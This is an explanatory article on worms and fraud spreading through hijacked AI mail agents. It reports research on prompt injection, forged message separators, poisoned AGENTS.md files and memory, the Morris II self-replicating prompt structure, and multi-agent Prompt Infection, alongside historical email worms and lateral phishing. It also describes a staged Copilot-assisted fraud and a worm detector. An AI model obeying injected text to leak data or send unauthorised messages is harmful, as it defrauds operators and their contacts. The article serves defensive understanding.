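# How compromised AI agents with messaging or tool access could spread harm to their contacts

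## What an AI agent with an inbox can do, and how it is hijacked

An AI agent is a language model that reads inputs and acts through tools, for example by sending mail or editing files. Its operator is the person or organisation it acts for and whose accounts it uses. A contact is any person or agent that receives messages or files from the operator or the operator's agent. Several companies now sell agents that work inside their customers' mailboxes. An outsider who gains control of such an agent can write to the operator's contacts in the operator's name, which those contacts usually have good reason to trust. Greshake, Endres and colleagues pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that a mail program built on a language model both reads and sends mail, so text planted in one message could travel from user to user as a worm, an attack that spreads from each victim to the next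 without further work by the attacker.

### The parts of an agent

Most agents share one design, which *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes. The developer writes a system prompt, which describes the available tools and sets rules of behaviour, and the operator adds a task. Ordinary software puts both into the context window, which is all the text the model receives when choosing its next step. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as one to fetch the unread mail. The software runs the tool and appends the result to the context window, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer.

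Text can also enter the context window through retrieval and memory. Retrieval means looking up stored documents or old mail and adding them to the window. Memory is a store of notes that the agent writes in one session and the software loads in a later one. The agent acts through connected accounts. The operator signs in to a mail service once, and the service issues an access token, a string of characters that lets the agent's software use the account from then on without the password.

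AI assistants gained the ability to send email fairly recently. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT's web version in June 2026, according to Digital Trends' *You can now send emails directly from ChatGPT on the web*, and TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* described a similar feature in Anthropic's Claude, which drafts a reply in Gmail and then sends it. How much a person sees before a message is sent depends on the settings. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks for approval before it sends, replies or forwards. In Auto mode it can do all of these without asking unless an automated check flags the action, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can start a task when a new Gmail or Slack message arrives, and that some apps offer a setting that allows all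 actions without confirmation. Google's always-on agent Gemini Spark also runs tasks in response to events. Google designed it to ask before sending communications, but Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* cautions that a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action.

### Orders and mail in one stream

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model obeys as if it were an instruction from its operator. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the agent's interface. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in mail, files or web pages that the agent reads while doing a legitimate job. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect injection as involving a user with an honest task, an agent, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls part of that source and doesn't need to be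 present when the agent reads it.

Programmers have largely fixed a similar weakness in older software, called SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form and the database runs them. The fix is to pass the visitor's text separately from the commands, so that the database cannot treat it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such separation. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection completely.

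Developers use labels to mark which parts of a model's input come from the user and which come from a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far these labels determine what a model treats as the source of a text. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical web text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. Then they took passages in the style of a model's private reasoning and labelled them as a user's message. The classifiers still rated those passages 85% likely to be the model's own reasoning, the same score as under the correct label. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This undermines any defence that relies on labels alone, because developers can control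 a text's label but not the style in which an attacker writes it.

Choi and colleagues found a variant in which the attacker imitates the punctuation that separates one message from the next. The mail service fills in the sender's address, but the attacker writes the body, and fake separators there can make the model treat part of a stranger's email as a second email from somebody the operator knows. Forgeries of this general kind worked in 31% to 43% of trials across six models when the data was in JSON, a common format for structured text. They still succeeded up to half the time against agent defences that had cut the success rate of ordinary injected commands to below 1%.

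Some hijacks contain no disguised command. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real, which the agent often cannot check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause, and gave them to an assistant whose operator had asked only for a summary, so it should not have replied to any of them. The open model Llama 3.3 70B replied in 50% of cases when the clause was neutral and 54% when it claimed authority. SecAlign, a version trained to resist injections, replied even more often, in 85% and 88% of cases. These are not the newest models, and the high rates with the neutral clause suggest over-eagerness more than deception, though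 the difference may not matter much to a contact who gets an unauthorised message.

Newer models follow injected instructions far less often in standard tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But much depends on how hard the attacker tries. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let an automated attacker adapt its story to the situation, its success rate against one email assistant rose from under 1% to 96.7%.

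### Three routes of compromise

In an account takeover, the attacker steals the operator's password or login session and gives the agent orders as if he were the operator. A model's resistance to prompt injection does not help, because the attack involves no injection. Approval requests also help little, because the attacker may be the one answering them.

An attacker who can only send text has a harder job but needs only an email address to begin. The attack can succeed even when all the software is working as its makers intended. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) breaks the attack into a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). For an agent with a mailbox, incoming mail is the source and the send function is the sink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an attacker cannot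 hijack an agent into sending email if the agent has no means of sending it.

The remaining route is to tamper with one of the agent's components, which may be a plug-in, a skill (a reusable set of instructions), a configuration file, a stored memory or an access token. This often gives the attacker persistence, meaning that the infection survives after the session in which it arrived. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) argues that such implants should be distinguished from a temporary injection because they need a different remedy. Deleting a malicious email does not clean a memory that the email has already altered, and replacing the model does not remove a malicious skill.

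A case from October 2026 shows the tampering route outside the laboratory. The firm Forever Security found a file called AGENTS.md, which coding agents check for standing instructions, in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install malware and hand over session tokens, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The researchers stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage and reproduced it with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They do not know how the file got there but suspect a compromised website.

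One way of hijacking an agent can lead to another. A stolen session token can give the attacker access to the operator's account. An attacker who can only send text may also be able to tamper with the agent's memory. The test cases in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) include emails meant to make a personal agent silently store a false limit on the user's daily payments, which could mislead the agent weeks later.

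### Three kinds of recipient

A person who receives a message from a hijacked agent sees a familiar name. Lateral phishing, an older fraud in which criminals use a hijacked account to email people who know its owner, relies on the same familiarity. If the recipient is another agent, the message goes straight into its context window, and perhaps no human ever looks at it.

In the mixed case, which is becoming common, an agent reads a person's mail before they do. Google has been extending AI Inbox, a Gmail feature that prepares tasks and personalised replies, to paying subscribers in the United States. Greshake and colleagues warned that attackers could make a model misreport what an email contains. Even an accurate summary may leave out odd phrasing that would have made a human reader suspicious. But the agent can also protect its operator. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told Llama 3.3 70B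 to summarise mail and report anything suspicious, it flagged 90% of about 4,300 injections written by people, while SecAlign flagged only 55%.

### The accountant's agent

In a hypothetical case, an accountant with 200 clients has an agent that reads new mail every morning and answers routine questions. An email about an invoice arrives from an office software supplier whose mailbox is controlled by an attacker. The email also contains instructions for the agent to tell all clients that the practice has a new bank account. The false bank details are the payload, the part of an attack that does the harm, as distinct from the part that spreads it.

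The email must first get past the spam filter, which is easier if it comes from a known supplier's address. It must then enter the agent's context window, which happens automatically if the agent opens every new email. If the accountant only asks about one client's tax return, the retrieval system has to select the supplier's email from thousands of others, so the attacker must have guessed which words would make it turn up.

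The model must then obey the planted instructions, and what the accountant has asked it to do strongly affects whether it does. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) advises against telling an agent to review emails and take whatever action is needed, because such a broad request makes it easier for someone else's instructions to steer the agent. In one attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, an email posing as a meeting follow-up succeeded in half of the tests when the user had asked for thorough research into the day's emails.

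After that, the agent needs the clients' addresses, a working send function and no effective check on its use. Anyone asked to approve 200 messages about a bank account should be alarmed, but they could well approve a single one to a large client if it were in a queue with thirty harmless replies.

Finally, a client has to pay into the wrong account, or a client's agent with authority to change the payment record has to do so. The attack fails if the client telephones the practice to check the account details, or if the agent can only draft changes for a person to confirm.

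Each condition holds only some of the time, and the chances multiply. Suppose the agent reads the email with probability 0.9, obeys it with probability 0.02, and gets its messages out with probability 0.5, and that one in ten of the accountant's 200 clients acts on them. The expected number of clients harmed is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 200 × 0.1, or 0.18. Only the 0.02 is based on a measurement, Gray Swan's figure for Opus 5. Allowing the attacker 15 attempts raises that figure, while leaving out the most patient attackers lowers it. The same email sent to a thousand such accountants would harm 180 clients on average. But if they all use the same product, a text that works on one agent will probably work on many, so the total is more likely to be almost zero or far more than 180.

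So far this is one-step harm, in which a bad message reaches the contacts and goes no further. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example from testing Atlas's browser agent. A planted email waits in a user's inbox until the user asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI's automated attacker found this attack, and the company used it to harden the agent. The letter contained nothing that could infect the chief executive's agent.

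To spread a worm, the accountant's agent would have to send clients the injection along with the false bank details. This requires a self-replicating prompt, which also makes the model copy the injection into its own output. The copy must arrive intact, and the client must have an agent that reads it, obeys it and can write to other contacts. Each passage from one victim to the next is called a hop. The outbreak grows only if the reproduction number, the average number of others each victim infects, is greater than one. A client without an agent can't pass the worm on but may still pay the wrong account. Conversely, in Matsuoka's analysis, an agent too restricted to do damage itself can still spread the worm. For example, the accountant's agent may have no access to any bank account but still deliver the injection to a client's agent that does.

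## Email worms and hijacked accounts: why mail from a known sender works

Worms that write to a victim's contacts are much older than AI agents. Melissa, first reported on 26 March 1999, was a macro virus, a small program inside a Microsoft Word document. CERT/CC (1999), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that gathered reports of computer attacks, explained how it spread. The email's subject line was "Important Message From" followed by the sender's full name, and its text described the attachment as a document the recipient had asked for. If the recipient opened the document and Word allowed macros to run, the program lowered Word's security settings and used Microsoft Outlook to mail itself to the first 50 entries in every address book it could read. If an entry was a mailing list, everyone on the list got a copy.

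Melissa also infected Word's template for new documents, so any document the victim wrote later could carry the virus. If a colleague opened one on an uninfected computer, Melissa mailed it to the colleague's contacts, along with any confidential information it contained.

Melissa appeared on a Friday and had reached more than 100,000 computers by Monday, according to a CERT/CC FAQ from May 1999. More than 300 organisations had reported infections, and one site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that Microsoft was also hit and limited its email traffic.

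CERT/CC did not class Melissa as a worm, because it could spread only after a person opened the document. But its author had nothing more to do after releasing it, and plenty of people opened the document. With 50 recipients per victim, the reproduction number is above one if more than one recipient in 50 opens the attachment on a computer with Word and Outlook.

ILOVEYOU followed on 4 May 2000. It mailed itself to every entry in all of the victim's address books and also spread through shared folders and chat channels. According to an early alert headed *WARNING*, the first report came from Norway at about nine in the morning, and by one in the afternoon there were reports from more than 20 countries. By the afternoon of 8 May, CERT/CC (2000) had reports of more than 500,000 affected systems at over 650 sites. The attachment's name ended in ".TXT.vbs", and Windows hid the last part by default,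 so the program looked like a harmless text file. The worm overwrote the victim's pictures and music.

Both attacks needed the recipient to open an attachment, which was likely because the email came from somebody they knew. CERT/CC said that people would most likely recognise the sender of ILOVEYOU, and urged them not to run emailed code, whoever sent it, unless they knew first-hand where it came from. The same advisory also told them never to open attachments "from an untrusted origin", which was little help to somebody whose copy had come from a friend. Filters that deleted mail with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" worked only until variants appeared with other subjects, such as "fwd: Joke".

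### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC certify

Both worms used the victim's own mail program, so they didn't have to forge a sender's address. Other attackers did forge addresses, which was easy because email's original design lets a sender put any address in the From line. Three checks now make forgery harder, all using the domain name system, a public directory in which the owner of a domain such as example.com can publish records.

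The first check, SPF (Sender Policy Framework), lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server then checks whether the server delivering a message is on the list. However, SPF tests a return address that readers normally never see, so a criminal could pass the check with their own domain while showing a bank's address in the From line.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server uses a secret key to add a digital signature covering the message's body and some of its headers. The owner of the signing domain publishes the matching public key. A valid signature shows that a server with the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. But the signing domain may differ from the one in the From line.

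DMARC closes this gap by passing a message only if it has passed SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one the reader sees. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), also lets the domain's owner publish a preference for how receivers should handle mail that fails, and ask for reports about the use of the domain's name.

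SPF, DKIM and DMARC authenticate the domain a message comes from, but not the person who sent it. Suppose an attacker has signed in to the mailbox of the accountant's office supplier and writes to the accountant from there. SPF passes because the supplier's usual server delivers the message, DKIM passes because that server adds its usual signature, and DMARC passes because the domain in the From line matches the one those checks verified. These results are correct, since the message did come from the supplier's domain. Mail from a hijacked AI agent that sends through its operator's account passes for the same reasons.

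*Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) treats a passed SPF or DKIM check as a sign that a phishing email came from a hijacked account and not from a forger.

### Mail from a friend and mail from a stranger

Once a message has passed the filters, its success depends on the recipient. In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) measured how much a familiar sender's name affects whether the recipient is deceived. In April 2005 they collected lists of friends from social networking sites and selected Indiana University students aged 18 to 24. Each student in the main group received an email that appeared to come from a friend, while the control group received the same message from an invented stranger with a university address. The email linked to a site that was clearly outside the university's domain and asked for the student's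 university password. An attack counted as successful only if the student entered a valid password. The university's own login service checked the passwords, and the researchers did not store them.

When the email appeared to come from a friend, 349 of 487 students (72%) entered their passwords, compared with 15 of 94 (16%) when it appeared to come from a stranger. The control group was small, but even at the unfavourable ends of the two confidence intervals (68% and 23%), the friend's name was almost three times as effective. Of the successful logins, 70% came in the first 12 hours. The site then displayed a false message saying it was overloaded and asking visitors to try again later, and some students returned and entered their passwords many times. Jagatic and colleagues concluded that the social setting had led people to overlook clues such as the wrong address in the browser.

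The 72% success rate is probably higher than an attacker could expect with the general public today. The subjects were young and had disclosed a lot about themselves online, and few people in 2005 knew how easily an email address could be forged. DMARC might now stop the forged messages, but an attacker who hijacks a friend's account can send mail under the friend's name without forging anything.

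People can also trust a sender they don't know. Jagatic and colleagues cite an exercise at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades in an email from a colonel who did not exist, though following a link is a smaller mistake than handing over a password.

### How criminals have used hijacked accounts

Ho and colleagues studied how real attackers use hijacked accounts, examining 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. The organisations were customers of Barracuda Networks, an email security company whose staff took part in the research. Using reports from users and their own detector, the researchers found that 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations had sent phishing emails to 101,276 recipients. They had chosen some of the organisations because of known attacks. Among the 69 picked at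 random, ten had at least one attack in the seven months.

Surprisingly few attackers used the owner's relationships. Of the 154, 63 wrote to large numbers of people with little connection to the account, and 39 wrote to colleagues across the organisation. Another 44 reached at least a third of the people the owner had emailed in the previous 30 days, which suggests they had looked at the owner's contacts. Two targeted other organisations in the same industry, and six fitted no clear pattern.

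The messages were also mostly generic. Ho and colleagues grouped them into 180 incidents, each made up of the messages sent from one account under one subject line. Only 13 incidents, or 7%, contained material specific to the recipient or the organisation, and only three addressed recipients by name. Nearly all the rest announced a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account. One explanation the researchers offer is that generic mail worked well enough, and reading through somebody's mailbox to write a better message wasn't worth the time.

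Of the 107 attackers who received replies, 27 wrote back to reassure doubtful recipients, for instance by confirming that they had sent the document and that it was safe to open. So a recipient who replies to check whether an email is genuine may get the answer from the attacker. Thirty attackers deleted the phishing emails or the replies within 30 seconds so that the account's owner wouldn't notice them. Most attacks went out during the owner's normal working hours.

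To estimate how often one hijacked account led to another, Ho and colleagues looked for people who received a phishing email and then began sending similar ones, usually within two days. By this test, 17 attackers (11%) took over at least one more account, 23 in total. The median successful attacker wrote to 542 fellow employees for each new account, and the most efficient wrote to 26.

One in 542 is far below 72%, but the two studies counted different things. Jagatic and colleagues counted everyone who gave up a password, while Ho and colleagues could count only accounts that went on to send phishing emails inside the same organisation. Their figure therefore leaves out victims whose passwords the criminal sold or used quietly. The attackers in Ho and colleagues' study also sent mostly generic mail to people who often barely knew the account's owner, whereas every student in the main Indiana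 group saw the name of a friend. Attackers who made fuller use of the trust in an account might succeed much more often than one time in 542.

Dividing the 23 new accounts by the 154 hijacked accounts gives a rough estimate of the reproduction number, 0.15. Even if the true figure was several times higher, lateral phishing in 2018 would have died out inside these organisations without continuing break-ins from outside. Melissa and ILOVEYOU spread much more effectively because the victim's computer automatically sent the next round of emails once the attachment was opened, whereas a lateral phisher first had to collect a password and sign in.

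The detector in the study caught 87% of the known incidents, with fewer than four false alarms per million emails. It relied mainly on rare web addresses and large numbers of recipients, so it would have had much less evidence for flagging a single well-written request to one person. The researchers acknowledge that their data probably underrepresents such attacks, because neither users nor the detector would easily notice them.

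### Fraud through business mailboxes

Targeted requests can bring in far more money than bulk mail. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to divert a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 such complaints, with losses of about $3.05 billion, or roughly $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost victims more. In 2024 there were 21,442 complaints and close to $2.8 billion in losses, according to Nacha's *FBI's IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025). CyberScoop noted that most of the money lost in 2025 left by wire transfer.

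These totals are an imperfect measure of harm from hijacked accounts, because the term generally also covers fraud from lookalike addresses and many victims never report to the FBI. Barracuda reported in June 2026 that attackers use one in seven compromised accounts to launch further attacks, and it expects the share to rise with automation.

An email can gain trust as it is forwarded. In a case from April 2026, Trend Micro, another security company, found that attackers had taken over a mailbox at a supplier and used it to email one of the supplier's business partners. Staff there forwarded the email to the people who would normally process it. By then it looked like both a message from a known supplier and a routine internal task.

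The link in the email led to a page on Kuse, a legitimate AI workspace where users can share files. The page showed a blurred document under the supplier's name and invited the reader to click for the full version. One user did, and typed a password into a fake Microsoft login page. The attackers used Kuse only to host the page on a reputable site, and they hijacked no AI agent. But the phishing email still spread through a human version of a hop, when an honest employee forwarded it because it looked like work.

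### An intruder with the owner's AI assistant

Most hijackers still sent generic mail even though tailored fraud pays so well, probably because reading someone else's correspondence took too much work. An AI assistant built into the mailbox can do that reading. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (August 2026) describes a staged attack in which Barracuda's testers used Microsoft's Copilot this way.

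The test began with an employee's account that the intruders already controlled. Barracuda's *The Red Team Report* (2026) had covered the break-in two months earlier, in a simulation that combined a phishing email, ClickFix (a trick that gets people to run a harmful command on their own computers) and a way around multifactor authentication, which requires a proof of identity besides the password.

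The intruders first had Copilot create an inbox rule that moved sign-in alerts to the Deleted Items folder, so that the employee wouldn't see them. Next they asked it about the company's structure and current conversations. Its answers led them to the chief executive, with whom the employee already had an email thread. Copilot then drafted a message in the employee's usual style, with a gap where the intruders put a link.

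The chief executive clicked the link, thinking it was an invoice. It led through a server that relayed traffic between the chief executive and the real login page and kept a copy of the session token. The intruders used that token to get into the second account without having to complete the multifactor check, then set up the same inbox rule there.

In the new mailbox, the intruders asked Copilot to summarize recent financial emails and within seconds learned that a $247,500 wire transfer was awaiting final approval. Copilot drafted an email in the chief executive's tone, asking the finance team to change the recipient's bank details. The email came from the real mailbox, passed every authentication check and referred to a real transaction. In the simulation, the finance team made the change and sent the money. Another rule diverted the team's replies to the intruders, who could answer any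 questions themselves. Copilot also helped them find and remove the messages that would have exposed them.

Because this was an account takeover, the intruders needed no prompt injection.

The intruders used the assistant to search two busy mailboxes and imitate two people's writing more quickly, and to set up the first rules without hunting through menus. The search was also less conspicuous, because they didn't have to download mail in bulk or run many odd-looking queries. The assistant gave them no new access rights. Copilot could read only what each account's owner could read, and the intruders reached the chief executive's mailbox by stealing a session token. Barracuda itself says the attack is not fundamentally new. Some hijackers in the 2018 data had already deleted their traces and answered worried replies by hand.

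It is uncertain how much the assistant would help a real criminal. This was a single demonstration by a company that sells protection against such attacks, and Barracuda gives no comparison with an intruder who did the same work manually. One successful run also doesn't show how often a chief executive would click or a finance team would pay. If better-written mail raised the number of new accounts per hijacked account about sevenfold, from the 0.15 in the 2018 data to just over one, lateral phishing could sustain itself inside an organisation. One attacker in that data already needed only 26 messages per new account, so a gain of this size is conceivable.

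ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* (2026) advises companies to give AI accounts only the access they need. If the assistant had been unable to create inbox rules or search years of financial mail, the intruders could still have done both by hand, but more slowly. A phone call to the chief executive would probably have stopped the theft, because the intruders controlled the executive's email but not the phone. Trend Micro recommends checking unusual requests from trusted suppliers by phone or another separate channel.

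## 2023 and 2024: prompts that copy themselves from one assistant to the next

A worm spreading among AI assistants would not need a macro, as Melissa did, or stolen passwords, as the lateral phishers of 2018 did, because the text an assistant reads can include instructions to send that same text on. In 2023 and 2024, several groups of researchers built their own assistants to test how well this works.

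Greshake and colleagues, who had pointed out the possibility, also gave an early demonstration. Their test assistant ran on one of OpenAI's models and could read mail, send mail and look up addresses. When it read an email containing an injection, it opened the address book and forwarded the email to the contacts there, whose assistants could then do the same. In another demonstration, the assistant saved part of an injection in its notes. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, which infected it again.

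The mail tools were mock-ups that returned prepared content, and Greshake and colleagues published sample outputs for these attacks but no success rates. It remained unclear how often a model would copy an injection accurately, and how many times in a row.

### How Morris II works

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) measured both with a worm they named Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the Internet in 1988. They published the paper in March 2024 and later revised it with larger tests.

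Morris II can spread only among applications that meet four conditions. The application must accept input from outside, as any mail program does, and automatically add new messages to the store it retrieves from. It must use what it retrieves when it writes messages, and it must exchange messages with other people's copies of the same application. Cohen and colleagues argued that the email assistants in Microsoft Copilot and Google Workspace met all four conditions, but did not attack either one. The attacker needs only to send one email and doesn't have to know which model the victim's assistant uses.

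That email contains a self-replicating prompt with three parts. It begins with a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to set aside its rules. A replication instruction tells the model to include the whole prompt in its output, and a further instruction sets the payload, such as listing private details from the operator's other emails. Cohen and colleagues call these parts j, r and m. If G is the model and ‖ means "followed by", a self-replicating prompt satisfies

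G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

Here pre and suf are harmless text before and after the prompt, and p₂ is the result of the payload, such as the list of private details. The harmless text and the list differ from one email to the next, but the model copies j, r and m exactly. The output therefore works as an input for the next model, and it still contains the same instructions after any number of rounds.

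In mathematics, a fixed point is an input that a function returns unchanged. In the simplest case that Cohen and colleagues gave in their first version, the whole input was a fixed point. In the revised definition only the instructions are, so the model can also answer the email it is replying to. Many different jailbreaks and payloads can fill the three slots, so a filter that looks for one wording will miss others, just as filters for the subject line "ILOVEYOU" missed emails with other subject lines.

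Suppose the accountant's assistant receives such an email. The mail program stores it with the rest of the correspondence, where it may sit inactive for weeks. Then a client writes with a question, and the accountant asks the assistant to draft a reply. The retrieval system selects old emails that resemble the client's, including the worm email. The model follows the worm's instructions and writes a reply that contains the prompt and other clients' private details. Once the accountant sends the reply, the client's mail program stores it, and the worm can spread from there. The same thing can happen when the accountant asks the assistant to write a new email on a given subject or expand a rough draft.

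The worm can't control where it spreads, because its prompt changes only what the model writes, and the mail program determines where the message goes. The private details therefore go to the accountant's correspondents, not to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues accordingly describe the attacker's aim as embarrassing people or spreading spam, propaganda and phishing links.

The first version of the research also included a faster variant for mail programs that use the model's output to decide what to do with a message. An image attachment with an embedded prompt made the program forward the image to new victims without waiting for a later email to trigger retrieval. Bruce Schneier, in the March 2024 post *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* on his blog Schneier on Security, called the research "a natural extension of prompt injection" but was pleased to see it working.

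### The Enron tests

For their main tests, Cohen and colleagues used real emails from Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. They picked 20 employees at random and gave each a mailbox of 50 received emails, 50 sent emails and the worm. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote 1,000 replies, 1,000 expanded drafts and 1,000 new emails based only on a subject line. An attempt fully succeeded if the system retrieved the worm and the model repeated the worm's prompt word for word and disclosed at least one private item. This standard is strict, since a slightly altered copy might also have worked.

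With 20 emails in the context window, the worm succeeded in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts, infecting about one new assistant for every five emails. It did worse when the model had only a subject line to write from, because the system then retrieved the worm less often. The worm email opened with Wikipedia's introduction to Enron, and the subject lines didn't mention the company.

The opening text strongly affected how often the system retrieved the worm. When the system retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it picked up the worm 77.1% of the time with the Wikipedia opening and 19.5% of the time with a friendly note of congratulation. The software used to measure similarity between emails also affected the rate. When the system retrieved 60% of the mailbox, it picked up the worm 57.1% of the time with Google's software and 34.7% of the time with a rival product.

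These rates depend heavily on the small size of the mailboxes. A system that retrieves 70% of a mailbox will retrieve the average email 70% of the time, so even the best opening did only slightly better than average. A system that retrieves 20 emails out of about 100 will retrieve the average email 20% of the time, so one success in five is roughly what to expect if the worm is no easier to retrieve than other mail and the model nearly always follows its instructions. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, a search that retrieves 20 would include the average email only 0.2% of the time. An attacker could improve on that by writing about something the victim discusses every day, but the Enron tests don't show by how much.

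Retrieving more emails makes it more likely that the worm is among them, but the extra text can also distract the model. Cohen and colleagues' earlier tests, which used 50 emails from one researcher's account, showed both effects. With 5 to 15 emails in the context window, Google's Gemini Pro always copied the worm's prompt and leaked data when the worm was present, but the system retrieved the worm only 5% to 10% of the time. With 35 to 50 emails, the system retrieved the worm at least 65% of the time, but the model copied it and leaked data in at most 30% of cases. The worm spread fastest at 20 to 30 emails, when it reached a new assistant once in every two to five emails.

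Extra emails in the context window affected the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash much less. To test how long the worm would keep copying itself, Cohen and colleagues passed it along 50 chains of 20 employees. At each hop, the model wrote an email for one employee with the worm in its context window, and that email became the worm for the next employee. The worm both copied itself and carried out its payload more than 90% of the time until the 11th hop, even with 100 emails in the context window. The rate then fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th hop. In a comparison of models using ten emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped to 64%.

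This test assumed that the system retrieved the worm at every hop, so it measured only how well the prompt survived copying. Degradation after 11 hops would offer little protection in a fast outbreak, because if every infected mailbox infected 20 others, the worm would reach more than a billion mailboxes in seven hops.

The worm copied itself more accurately than it extracted email addresses. Of the addresses that Gemini 1.5 Flash returned, 26% did not appear in the ten emails it had read, and the share rose to 37% with 100 emails. The model had often constructed an address from a person's name.

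Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025) presented a peer-reviewed version at a computer security conference and renamed the worm RAGworm, after retrieval-augmented generation (writing with the help of retrieved documents). According to Cohen's (2025) abstract, each infected client compromised 20 new ones within the first one to three days. That is a reproduction number of at least 20, compared with roughly 0.15 for lateral phishing in the 2018 data. But the worm spread through a test network of email assistants, while the phishing data came from real companies with defences and sceptical employees.

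### Virtual Donkey

A worm that copies its own instructions leaves an obvious trace, because the same text appears in the model's input and output. Cohen and colleagues built a detector, Virtual Donkey, on this principle. It compares each email the assistant writes with every email the model was given, using three standard measures of overlap: one counts identical sequences of words, another also accepts near matches, and the third finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. A small statistical classifier uses the highest score on each measure to determine whether to warn the user. The detector is fast and takes little compute because it doesn't call a language model again.

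Cohen and colleagues trained the classifier on 70% of a set of 10,000 outputs, half of them containing the worm, and tested it on the rest. It caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless emails. If one email in 1,000 carried a worm, a user would see about 15 false alarms for every worm caught.

They then tested the detector on payloads, jailbreaks and mail that were not in its training data. They describe it as robust to these changes, but their detailed results are mixed.

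| Test material | Worms caught at the default setting | False alarms at the default setting | False alarms when set to catch every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron mail with the original worm | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Payload: replies in the style of a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Payload: a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Payload: advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| 20 other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
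| Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

Catching the last few worms usually meant flagging about half, or even most, of the harmless mail. But a detector can end an outbreak without catching every worm. If each infected client would otherwise infect 20 others, and everyone used Virtual Donkey and heeded its warnings, a 1.2% miss rate would cut the reproduction number to 0.24, ending the outbreak. With the 6.4% miss rate seen on the Clinton emails, the reproduction number would be 1.28, and the worm would keep spreading.

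A more serious weakness is that Cohen and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade the detector. If a prompt told the model to reword the instructions at every hop, the detector would have less overlap to find, though each rewording might also damage the worm's instructions.

They also considered letting the assistant store mail only from known senders. That would keep out a stranger's first email but do much less against later copies, which come from people the victim already corresponds with.

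### Spread inside a team of agents

A worm can also spread within a single product if several agents divide the work and pass messages to one another. Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied this case in *Prompt Infection*. Their prompt also hijacks the model, sets a payload and copies itself, and it includes a data field that agents add to as the prompt passes between them. In their data theft example, the agent that reads web pages picks up the prompt but has no access to customer records. It passes the prompt to a database agent, which adds the records to the data field. A programming agent then writes code that sends them to the attacker. In attacks aimed at deceiving the user, the last agent leaves the copied prompt out of its reply, so the user sees only the harmful answer.

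Lee and Tiwari built teams of agents in which one read an email, a PDF or a web page and others planned, summarised and edited the result. They ran 360 combinations of user request and attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. For comparison, they also used a simpler injection that passed an instruction to the second agent without asking it to copy anything.

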